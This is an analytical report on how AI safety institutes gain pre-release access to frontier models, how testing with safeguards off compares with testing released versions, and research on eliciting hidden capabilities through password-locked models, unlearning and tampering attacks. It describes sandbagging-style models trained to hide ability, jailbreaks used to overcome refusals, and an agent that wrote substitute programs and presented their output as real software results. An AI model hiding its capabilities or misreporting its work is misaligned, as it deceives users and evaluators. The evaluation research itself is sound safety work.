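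Deep access for testing safeguards doesn't have to include a model without them. A team trying to break a filter needs it switched on, and benefits from knowing how it works. An ordinary user whose attack fails sees only a refusal, while a tester who can see which layer stopped the attack can aim the next attempt at that layer. The company can then repair the weaknesses the team finds before criminals find them. A model without safeguards can still help the team check whether an answer that got past the filter is as harmful as the unprotected model's would have been. The 2025 collaborations are good evidence that the institutes could examine safeguards closely, but the phrase "deep system access" alone doesn't establish what the underlying models could do.

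Some of AISI's work requires a model as close as possible to the finished one. In November 2025 it published tests of whether three Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, would act against their users' or developers' intentions. Removing a model's safety training could change the behaviour these tests measure, so using an ordinary snapshot made sense.

The next month, AISI published combined results from two years of testing in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to the report, models' success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour had risen from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. Models had also begun to complete hacking tasks that normally require ten or more years of experience. Pooling the results let AISI show the public how capabilities were changing without disclosing what any one company had given it.

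The British government also keeps some information about its tests private. In January 2026 a member of parliament noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI access to Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models under test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a copy of the parliamentary record. Information about a British test may therefore be missing because of government policy, regardless of what the company would have allowed.

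### UK AISI's tests from April to August 2026

AISI published more about individual models in 2026, particularly about hacking. Its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 included The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done so before. AISI warned that the results did not necessarily reflect what ordinary users could get from the model, and it tested GPT-5.5's safeguards separately. In 2024, it had asked for a similar separation between tests of ability and tests of protection.

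AISI also had early access to the Anthropic models that followed. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a government minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of a handful of organisations to have both Mythos and Fable before release. AISI's work on Fable 5 included trying to break its safeguards, so the institute must have had a version with them in place.

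AISI described its usual set-up most clearly in August 2026, in its account of an incident in which agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations. It wrote that it had deliberately disabled the developers' hacking classifiers to measure the models' maximum ability, and that such choices were common practice in frontier evaluations. This was safeguards-off access, but the models may still have been trained to refuse some requests.

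### What CAISI's statement of May 2026 establishes

On 5 May 2026 the American centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. It also said that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. This is the broadest official statement that outside testers get such versions.

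The count of 40 includes tests after release as well as before, and possibly other research. It does not show which models CAISI tested, which companies supplied them, or how many came with fewer safeguards. "Frequently" could mean that safeguards were reduced in ten evaluations or in thirty-five.

No other source independently confirms the claim. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* repeated it at the time, but referred to models that CAISI would study in future, whereas NIST had described what developers already did. The article also reported that CAISI had recently examined a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. If the 40 include tests like that one, which need no company's permission, the number with special access is smaller still.

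In June, White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to take down the May announcement and to stop publishing its assessments while the government put a new executive order into effect. This made CAISI's work harder to check. The account comes from people familiar with the matter, quoted in a *Wall Street Journal* story that the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally. The White House restricted publication but not access, and nothing in the story suggests that companies began to send fewer or more heavily guarded models.

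The centre still assessed some open-weight models. One was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. That assessment was still the latest item on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page in November. In July UK AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, which found it less capable at hacking than the leading American closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so neither assessment is evidence of what American companies provide in private.

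By November the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in an Associated Press story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics told the Associated Press that the change could lead to altered or muted findings. Others thought it might bring the centre more influence and money. The May agreements allow tests in classified settings, and the results could stay secret even if the White House lifted its restrictions on publishing.

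### September 2026: the models that Britain did not get

UK AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic launched it on 1 September 2026, only for a set of American organisations. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (9 September). The article draws on a *Financial Times* report in which British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. In June, the US government had already temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

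OpenAI took a different course in the same week. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, de Zoete also wrote that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. Britain had therefore not been singled out, but it had lost access that it was used to having.

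On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until American agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September. A senior American official explained that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

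That explanation is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of Astra before its release only three weeks earlier. American agencies may have finished with Astra in time for OpenAI to give it to AISI. The policy may also have been newer, or less consistently applied, than the official suggested. It is also uncertain whether the request explains the decision on Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, but Anthropic declined to comment. In its launch announcement, the company said only that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to more partners at home and abroad.

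On its face, the request was about the order of testing. AISI would lose some days if the American review ended well before a launch, but if the review ran up to the launch date, AISI would lose the whole period in which a developer can still change or delay a model in response to testers' findings.

Together, the two governments' decisions limited public knowledge more than either would have alone. American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, but the US testing centre had been told not to publish, and UK AISI, which was still publishing, had not received the model. The public had only Anthropic's own account of what Mythos 5.1 could do and whatever private testers were allowed to disclose.

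### Access returns, and AISI tests GPT-6.2 Astra

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) repeated the news the next day, adding that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had immediately responded to questions. Narayan, by then Britain's AI minister, confirmed the change in a speech in London on 12 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since before the interruption, and the reports of the reversal do not specify whether Anthropic then provided it.

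Narayan was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models, but he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. On 24 October the government promised the institute another £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. The institute can use the money for more staff and better tests, but not to obtain unreleased models from companies that don't want to share them.

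The clearest evidence that access has resumed is a set of tests AISI published on 1 December, covering OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The tests used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which AISI had built with the American security firm SpecterOps without planting a route for an attacker to find. Each model started on a machine with no login details for the company's systems and had to gain control of the protected research area. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

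AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards disabled. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, according to OpenAI, the institute used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and the public version has stricter protections against high-risk hacking requests. OpenAI had put the model on sale about two weeks before AISI published its results. It is unclear from the coverage whether "disabled" refers only to filters outside the model or also to the model's training to refuse.

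AISI described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling" in a blog post quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is mostly fair as a claim about the models' ability, since better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved their performance. But some of the conditions made the task easier. No human or AI defenders were watching the network, AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often such an attack would succeed against a well-defended company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar point but still advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

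The table sets out the three questions for the main tests. "Not stated" again means that the source leaves the detail out.

| Model and date | Institute | Before release? | Safeguards reduced or off? | Results published? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), Nov 2024 | Both | Yes | Not stated in the summary | Yes | AISI |
| o1, Dec 2024 | Both | Yes | Not stated in the summary | Yes | AISI |
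| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | UK AISI | Yes, a snapshot | Not stated | Yes | AISI |
| More than 40 evaluations, to May 2026 | CAISI | Some | "Frequently" | Only some | NIST |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated | Not stated; results may not reflect public use | Yes | Digital Watch |
| Mythos and Fable, June 2026 | UK AISI | Yes | Not stated | In part | Westminster Brief |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, Sept 2026 | UK AISI | No | No version received | Nothing to publish | ITPro |
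| GPT-6 Astra, Sept–Dec 2026 | UK AISI | Yes | Off in the Zero Energy test | Yes | ITPro; Help Net Security |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Dec 2026 | UK AISI | Yes | Off | Yes | TRT Haber; Help Net Security |

### No model at all, or only the public one

An institute that receives nothing before release can't test the safeguards, compare the model with its predecessors or warn anyone about a new ability. It has to rely on the developer's system card, but it knows that it has no results of its own. An institute that receives only the released version can do useful work on safeguards and ordinary behaviour, but it may misread its capability scores, because a low score looks like evidence that the model is harmless.

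If AISI had tested the public Fable 5.1 instead of Mythos 5.1, for example, it could have learned a lot about Fable's classifiers. But Fable's hacking scores would have been roughly those of the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answers the requests that the classifiers block. An official might have concluded that Anthropic's newest model was no more dangerous than one already on the market.

OpenAI's models show how the released version could even reverse a trend. On OpenAI's own tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI. Suppose that a tester put the same requests to both public models and gave no marks for refusals. Sol would answer 41% of them and Astra 8.5%, so Astra would have to be almost five times as accurate on the requests it answered just to equal Sol's score. A tester could easily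 report that the danger had fallen. With safeguards disabled, AISI found that Astra could break into a network that had defeated Sol every time. (The requests in OpenAI's tests differ from the steps of a long attack, so the arithmetic shows only the direction of the error.)

Whether testing only the released version is better than testing no model depends on the decision a government faces. Testing the released version can help officials judge whether the public product is safe to use next week. But to prepare hospitals and banks for attackers who steal a model or get past its filters, they need to test the version with safeguards off. For that purpose, a reassuring score from the released version could do more harm than no score, because officials might delay their preparations.

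People are also more likely to notice when a testing institute gets no access to a model than when it gets a version with safeguards on. When AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, the *Financial Times* reported it within nine days, and AISI's director soon explained it to a member of parliament. If a company had supplied the model with its filters on, AISI would still have appeared on the list of testers, and the public might never have learned that it lacked an unfiltered version.

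## The same model tested with and without its safeguards

Testers can most directly measure how much capability safeguards hide by giving the same test to the released version of a model and to a version without safeguards, then comparing the scores. Bowen and colleagues reviewed developers' published safety reports in March 2025 and found that few had made this comparison. Google had tested only the released version of Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities. It reported that the model refused more often than its predecessors, but gave no refusal rate. Meta summed up its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, without specifying which version it had tested. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, but didn't define how rarely that version refused and gave no results for the released models. OpenAI did best, comparing the two versions in detail on weapons-related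 tasks in its 2024 report on o1.

Outside testers had also usually tested only one version. Bowen and colleagues counted METR's tests of GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and UK AISI's first published results, as tests of released models. They suggested that limited access might be the reason.

### Why one score can mislead

Testing only the released version can hide a dangerous ability. It can also cause a false alarm, because a model that answers every dangerous question may be harmless if its answers are wrong. A score from the version without safeguards doesn't, on its own, show whether the public product would give users the same answers.

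Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with their chemistry test, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 55% accurate and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. Both complied with only 10–15% of the dangerous requests. If the limit were 60% accuracy, both models would be below it and would also pass on refusals, and the team thought that even publishing the models' weights might be safe. If the limit were 80%, GPT-4o would be below it too. A developer that looked only at ability would then miss GPT-4o's weak refusals, and might carry them into a more capable successor.

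The team had only the released models for these results, so it could not compare the same model with and without its safeguards. It made that comparison only for five of Meta's Llama 3 models, whose safeguards it removed by fine-tuning them on 55 harmful requests with detailed answers. Llama 3.1 8B went from refusing 80% of the dangerous chemistry questions to 8%, and its accuracy on the multiple-choice version barely changed, from 54% to 52%. Llama 3.3 70B went from refusing 64% to 21%, and its accuracy stayed at 66%.

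However, the models' accuracy on the dangerous questions did not rise as it should have. For the 8B model it fell from 18% to 15%, and for Llama 3.3 70B it rose only from 15% to 23%. One of the smaller models, before fine-tuning, got 18% of the questions right while supposedly refusing 84% of them. Bowen and colleagues attribute such inconsistencies to their automatic grader and trust the multiple-choice scores more. There were only 39 dangerous questions, so the 8B model's fall amounts to about one question. The paper makes a good case for paired tests but provides little evidence of how large the gaps are in the most capable models.

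### OpenAI's own comparisons

In early 2025, OpenAI published several comparisons of the same model with and without safeguards, from tests its own staff ran. The gaps were widest on openly dangerous tasks. The *o3-mini system card* includes long questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. On the four stages that involve physical work, the pre-mitigation version of o3-mini either passed more than 20% of the time or had at least twice GPT-4o's pass rate. The released version reliably refused. The *Deep research system card* covers a model that browses the web and writes reports. Its pre-mitigation version scored above 20% on every stage of the same test, even without browsing, while post-mitigation models scored 0% on all the physical stages.

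Other tasks show that refusals can affect one step of a job but not another. OpenAI connected o3-mini to a web browser and gave it tasks a laboratory assistant might do. The pre-mitigation and released versions both found the genetic sequence of an Ebola virus online with a 92% success rate. When asked to order synthetic DNA, the pre-mitigation version again succeeded 92% of the time, while the released version never succeeded. (OpenAI describes these as success rates over ten attempts, which can't produce 92%, so the exact figure is unreliable.) With a different set-up, neither version could place the order, so refusals made no difference to the score.

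The gaps were smaller on question-and-answer tests. Deep research scored 62% on 350 virology questions before mitigations and 55% after, with browsing on both times. On a test of practical laboratory know-how, o3-mini scored 68% before mitigations, and the released version scored at most 63%.

Sometimes the released version did better. When OpenAI asked o3-mini to find mistakes in 108 laboratory protocols, the released version scored 23% and the pre-mitigation version 18%. The gap is only five or six questions and could easily be chance. A result from 2024 is harder to attribute to chance. The released version of o1-preview found the Ebola sequence every time and the pre-mitigation version never did, although both versions of o1 found it 83% of the time. Refusals can't explain the o1-preview gap, because the version that did worse refused less. The two versions probably differed in how well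 they used their tools.

OpenAI's written results on hacking cover only the released versions of these models. Without browsing, deep research solved 82% of challenges at high-school level, 55% at college level and 47% at professional level. A score for the pre-mitigation version would have been difficult to compare with these, because OpenAI had manually adjusted that version's settings and tools to improve its results without browsing, and had not done so for the released version. Any gap would have reflected both the removal of safeguards and the testers' extra effort.

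When the filters on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 block a hacking request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Comparing Fable with Mythos 5.1 on hacking would therefore amount to comparing Opus 4.8 with Mythos, even though Fable and Mythos look like the same model with and without safeguards.

### SecureBio's comparison of GPT-5

SecureBio's 2025 test of GPT-5 provides the most informative comparison from an outside tester. Its questions covered virology, human pathogens and molecular biology. The longer tasks included designing DNA fragments that a laboratory could assemble, and designing fragments that would also evade DNA suppliers' checks for dangerous sequences.

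The table puts SecureBio's results beside the main pairs from OpenAI. A positive gap means that the stripped version did better.

| Model | Test | Run by | Released version | Stripped version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Finding the Ebola sequence | OpenAI | 100% | 0% | −100 |
| o1 | Finding the Ebola sequence | OpenAI | 83% | 83% | 0 |
| o3-mini | Ordering DNA, with a browser | OpenAI | 0% | 92% | +92 |
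| o3-mini | Correcting lab protocols | OpenAI | 23% | 18% | −5 |
| Deep research | Virology questions | OpenAI | 55% | 62% | +7 |
| Deep research | Physical steps of a biological threat | OpenAI | 0% | Above 20% | More than +20 |
| o3 | Human pathogen questions | SecureBio | 58.3% | 46.0% | −12.3 |
| GPT-5 | Virology questions | SecureBio | 41.4% | 37.7% | −3.7 |
| GPT-5 | Human pathogen questions | SecureBio | 53.7% | 42.9% | −10.8 |
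| GPT-5 | Molecular biology questions | SecureBio | 48.0% | 48.2% | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 | Designing DNA fragments | SecureBio | Refused | 97.5% | No released score |
| GPT-5 | Evading DNA suppliers' checks | SecureBio | Refused | 57.9% | No released score |
| GPT-5 | Long virology design task | SecureBio | Refused | 82.5% | No released score |
| GPT-5 | Programming a lab robot | SecureBio | Refused | 15% | No released score |

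The helpful-only model's four scores on the long tasks varied widely. It was almost flawless at designing fragments but scored below the human baseline of 22% on programming a robot. Testers needed the helpful-only version to see this difference, which matters for judging which steps of an attack the model would make easier.

The refusal formula, in which a score equals (1 − r) × a, helps to show what the other gaps mean. For deep research on virology, take the pre-mitigation score as the true accuracy, so a = 0.62. The released version scored 0.55, so

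0.55 = (1 − r) × 0.62, which gives r ≈ 0.11

If refusals were the only difference between the two versions, the released one would have refused about 11% of the questions, or 40 of the 350. That is plausible. GPT-5's results on human pathogens are not so easy to explain. Here a = 0.429 and the released version scored 0.537, so

0.537 = (1 − r) × 0.429, which gives r ≈ −0.25

The formula assumes that the two versions are equally capable. This assumption must be wrong for this pair, because the formula gives a negative number of refusals.

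### What experts found when they used helpful-only models

OpenAI has also asked specialists to work with its models, because a benchmark score doesn't show what someone could accomplish with a model over several hours. Seven biologists had access to the pre-mitigation o3-mini for a week while they answered the long questions about biological threats. According to OpenAI, all seven found it significantly useful beyond what the internet offered. Four said it sped up their searches and provided information they wouldn't have found online, although it sometimes invented details.

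In a fuller trial in July 2025, seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). They had it retrieve and troubleshoot laboratory protocols, operate biological design software and find ways to disguise purchases of dangerous materials. On average, they rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10. It answered knowledge questions almost as well as a specialist, but it was less reliable at carrying out tasks on a computer, partly because of technical faults.

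The experts thought the model would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already had laboratory experience and could use it to do days of reading in minutes. An undergraduate would still need practical skills and judgement. The model also gave wrong details that could make someone with moderate experience waste months of work and thousands of dollars. The experts were most worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

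Two other groups tested the pre-mitigation or helpful-only agent. Eight SecureBio staff members gave it ten difficult questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. Specialists from Signature Science, a company that works on national security and the life sciences, asked it to help design new biological threats. It summarised published work well, but they found that it was not significantly more helpful than existing resources for designing a threat that was new, feasible and dangerous.

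OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological capability, its category for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, and applied stronger safeguards. It acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model had crossed this threshold. OpenAI's Boaz Barak said that without mitigations the agent could narrow a novice's knowledge gap and offer advice closer to a specialist's (Fortune, 2025). He based this on OpenAI's own evaluations and the views of outside experts.

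When SecureBio tested the helpful-only GPT-5 by hand a month later, it was broadly similar in ability to the helpful-only o3, according to OpenAI.

These trials do not measure the gap between the two versions, because the experts did not repeat the work with the released version. They also give only indirect evidence about novices. Experts know which questions to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so their estimate of how a beginner would fare is an informed guess. The trials are more useful for identifying where the model's help was strong and where it failed. They showed that the model could find an obscure paper but would mislead someone at the laboratory bench. That detail helps in deciding on safeguards, and an average score would not reveal it.

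### Why some gaps are small

The gaps in the table's question-and-answer rows are small partly because the test designers chose questions that models would answer, so these rows may understate what stripped versions add. SecureBio's virology test, for example, leaves out overtly hazardous material. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had turned off the model's biological content filter but left its refusal training in place. The model answered every virology question and scored 52.0%, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested. It also answered every molecular biology question and refused only 0.1% of those on human pathogens.

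A developer may not need to build a dangerous model for such tests. But the same version of GPT-5.5 wholly or partly refused 23% of the runs in which SecureBio asked it to evade DNA suppliers' checks. It refused even more often on most of a set of nine protein-design tasks, and SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions from the few runs that remained. Testers can measure a model's background knowledge without making dangerous requests, and so avoid refusals. They most need a version without safeguards when they test whether the model can put that knowledge to harmful use.

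Testers can also sometimes get past a model's refusals without a special version from its developer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares helpful-only versions of the company's own open-weight models with the Chinese models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. OpenAI had no helpful-only versions of the Chinese models, so it used jailbreak prompts to overcome their refusals. All of them seemed able to assemble information about every stage of creating a biological threat. The comparison was uneven because OpenAI's models could browse the web and the Chinese models couldn't.

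Jailbreaking works worst on the best-protected models, so for them it is a poor substitute for testing a version that doesn't refuse. The outsiders who spent over 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5 didn't find a universal jailbreak, and a tester with a week before release is unlikely to do better. Even when a jailbreak succeeds, a poor answer might reflect the strange prompt more than the model's ability.

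A third way to manage without a version that has no safeguards is to count the refusals and leave them out of the score, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.5. This is becoming less reliable as refusals become less clear-cut. OpenAI's earlier training aimed to make models either help fully or refuse outright, but starting with GPT-5, it trained them to give the most helpful answer they safely can. Such a model may answer a dangerous question in general terms, and a grader who doesn't recognise the vagueness as a safeguard could mistake it for ignorance.

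Conversely, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then did part of it anyway. In one protein-design task, every run contained a refusal, but some answers still earned marks. The model would refuse to recommend a tool for the dangerous purpose and then name several suitable tools for a harmless one. SecureBio's corrected scores exclude every run with a refusal, so they leave out help that a user could have obtained. Testing a helpful-only version avoids most of this difficulty, because the tester can compare total scores without deciding which answers count as refusals.

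Charnock and colleagues point out that access to a model's reasoning can help a tester tell a refusal, or a model that only appears to underperform, from a real limit on ability. This can help when no version without safeguards is available, but it doesn't provide the answers that such a version would have given.

### When the helpful-only version is less able

The most serious problem with using helpful-only models as stand-ins is that they may be less capable. On human pathogen questions, GPT-5's helpful-only version scored 10.8 points below the ordinary one, and o3's scored 12.3 points below. Scores on these questions typically varied by only about three points from run to run, which is too little to explain these gaps. SecureBio also found that refusals were rare or absent on the question-and-answer tests, so the ordinary versions didn't gain an advantage by answering selectively.

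The cause of the drop is uncertain. OpenAI makes helpful-only models through post-training, and the changes that remove refusals could damage other abilities. The two versions of GPT-5 are also dated 13 and 26 July, so other parts of their training may have differed. The similar drop in o3 makes a one-off accident less likely. But a drop isn't inevitable, since Bowen and colleagues' Llama models kept almost all their multiple-choice accuracy after brief fine-tuning.

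A pre-mitigation model, as Bowen and colleagues define it, should be at least about as capable as the released version on subjects where neither refuses. Testers can check this by giving both versions a harmless test first. GPT-5's helpful-only version would have passed such a check on molecular biology, where it scored nearly the same as the ordinary version, but o3's would have failed, scoring 41.1% against the ordinary version's 49.2%. A tester who knew this would treat the helpful-only o3's other results as underestimates.

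Another remedy is to run both versions on every test and use the higher score, much as Anthropic did on some biology tests of Mythos 5.1. But that doesn't help when the released version refuses everything, because then there is only one score. GPT-5's helpful-only version scored 57.9% on evading suppliers' checks. If it was weaker there by the same proportion as on human pathogen questions, a fully able model would have scored about 72%. Nobody has shown that the loss is the same on both tests, but adding a margin of that size seems prudent.

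Some helpful-only versions are weak, but on the long tasks, a helpful-only score that is somewhat too low is still far more informative than a refusal from the released version.

### Ability and tendency

Testing a helpful-only model also reveals little about how willing the public product would be to do something harmful. Two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours with the helpful-only ChatGPT Agent, partly to assess its willingness to answer high-risk questions. OpenAI had trained that version to answer anything, so its compliance couldn't show whether the public product would answer them too. The virologists' findings about its knowledge are more useful. For example, they found that it could combine background, experimental design and practical help in one conversation.

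When the same agent couldn't install a piece of biological design software, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the real software's. Removing the model's safeguards might have made it less honest, and a tester with only the helpful-only version couldn't rule this out. But OpenAI reports that SecureBio had seen the same failure in o3, so it may be a more general fault.

The obvious approach is to test abilities on the version without safeguards and tendencies on the ordinary one, as UK AISI did with Claude Opus 4.5. Testing tendencies on both versions can also help, because the one without safeguards may reveal a tendency that safety training only suppresses. If both versions deceive people equally often, the safety training has not reduced deception.

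Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours in conversation with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 that still had their trained refusals. This let them test how willing the models were to help. The models usually offered general direction and withheld practical detail, but a harmless-sounding explanation sometimes weakened their refusals. The scientists couldn't establish how much the models knew about two of the team's specialist areas of virology, because the models refused too many questions.

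## Controlled experiments on capabilities that ordinary tests miss

When SecureBio compared two versions of GPT-5, it couldn't check either score against the model's true ability, which nobody knew. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring an open model's ability, training the model to hide it, and then finding out which testing methods bring it back. They call such a model a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists study.

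In most of these experiments, the model attempts the task and gets it wrong, much as a weaker model would, rather than refusing. A tester who counted refusals would find few or none, and would have no obvious reason to doubt the low score.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Without the password, the models imitate a much weaker model. The experimenters can measure a model's true ability with the password, then see how close a testing method gets to that score without it.

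The team says a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers on a representative set of tasks, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it could not include a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary supplies the skill. By this definition, a tester can never quite show that a model lacks a capability, because a better prompt might exist.

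Most of the experiments used models with about 7 billion weights and four kinds of task: writing code, solving math problems, explaining what is wrong with code, and answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on demonstrations (examples of correct answers) and tested them on different problems.

On tasks with long written answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. On the fault-finding task, the standard demonstrations never brought the models back to the score they reached with the password, probably because these demonstrations were hard for them to imitate. The models did recover that score when the demonstrations came from the strong model whose performance the experimenters had hidden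 behind the password.

Poor demonstrations worked less well. Locked models trained on Llama 7B's answers, which were often wrong, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their true ability, regardless of the number of answers. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions Anthropic could draw from its tests of Claude 3, because those tests relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

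If nobody can write correct answers but someone can recognise them, a tester can use reinforcement learning instead, letting the model try many times and rewarding its successes. This recovered most of the ability on code and fault-finding. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were few correct solutions to reward. It recovered nothing from a model locked into producing random text.

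### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

One worked example can restore a skill that takes an enormous amount of training to acquire, because a password-locked model already has the skill. Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the demonstrated answer becomes more likely. A small change can't teach a model to write good code, but it can stop a model that already knows how from imitating the weaker model. Each word of a long solution pushes the weights in that direction. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, which carries much less information and is easier to memorise.

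Other results from the same experiments fit this explanation. Fine-tuning on one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, and training on one subject could unlock another even when the two had different passwords. The most telling result is that fine-tuning on the weak model's own answers slightly improved performance on two of the four tasks, even though there was very little to learn from those answers.

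Even so, a higher score after training could mean that the model has learned something new. Experimenters guard against this by testing on problems that were not in the training set, so that memorised answers don't help, and by keeping the training set small. In a model with a known lock, they can also calculate how much of the hidden ability came back:

recovery = (score after training − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

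A value near 1 suggests that training did little more than remove the lock, while a value well above 1 means that it also improved the model in some other way. The remaining check is to give the same training to a comparison model with no hidden ability. If that model improves just as much, the first model's gain is poor evidence of a hidden ability.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of unlocking hidden capabilities in models, including worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals, and fine-tuning on correct answers. Fine-tuning was generally the most effective, according to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026). Hofstätter and colleagues also used circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts the internal patterns behind a skill, to make some locks harder to undo. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black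 and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning could still unlock those models, but steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, could not.

### Recovering knowledge that a developer tried to remove

Some developers and researchers try to delete dangerous knowledge from a model after training it, a process called unlearning. These models have no planted password, so a low score could mean that the knowledge is gone or only that it is harder to reach.

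*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested 65 versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, each modified by one of eight unlearning methods, on multiple-choice biology questions related to weapons. The original model got 70% right, and the best version from each unlearning method got between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

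The team then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five searched for effective prompts. The other six were tampering attacks, which change the model's weights or internal activity. Four of these changed the weights by fine-tuning or pruning. The recovery formula also applies here, with the original model's score replacing the password score. On the best version from each of the eight methods, the most successful prompt attack recovered between 2% and 30% of the lost accuracy. The most successful tampering attack recovered between 70% and 100% for seven of the eight.

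The eighth method limited recovery to about 19%, but it also damaged the model so badly that it struggled to write fluently, which makes the method useless to a developer who wants to sell the model.

None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 128 examples or 16 updates to the weights. On six of the eight methods, a single update based on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points. Some of the training text came from biology papers, so the models could in principle have been relearning the subject. However, the best tampering attack raised the untouched Llama model's score by only one point, so it learned almost nothing new from the papers. A model whose knowledge had really been removed might still have relearned some of it, but a single update seems far too little to teach so much biology.

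Che and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could help testers anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. UK AISI then tried its own attack, which it kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. A tester could reasonably use fine-tuning for a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might extract, but the five exceptions show that the estimate is not a guaranteed upper limit. All 65 models came from the same small Llama model, and others may behave differently.

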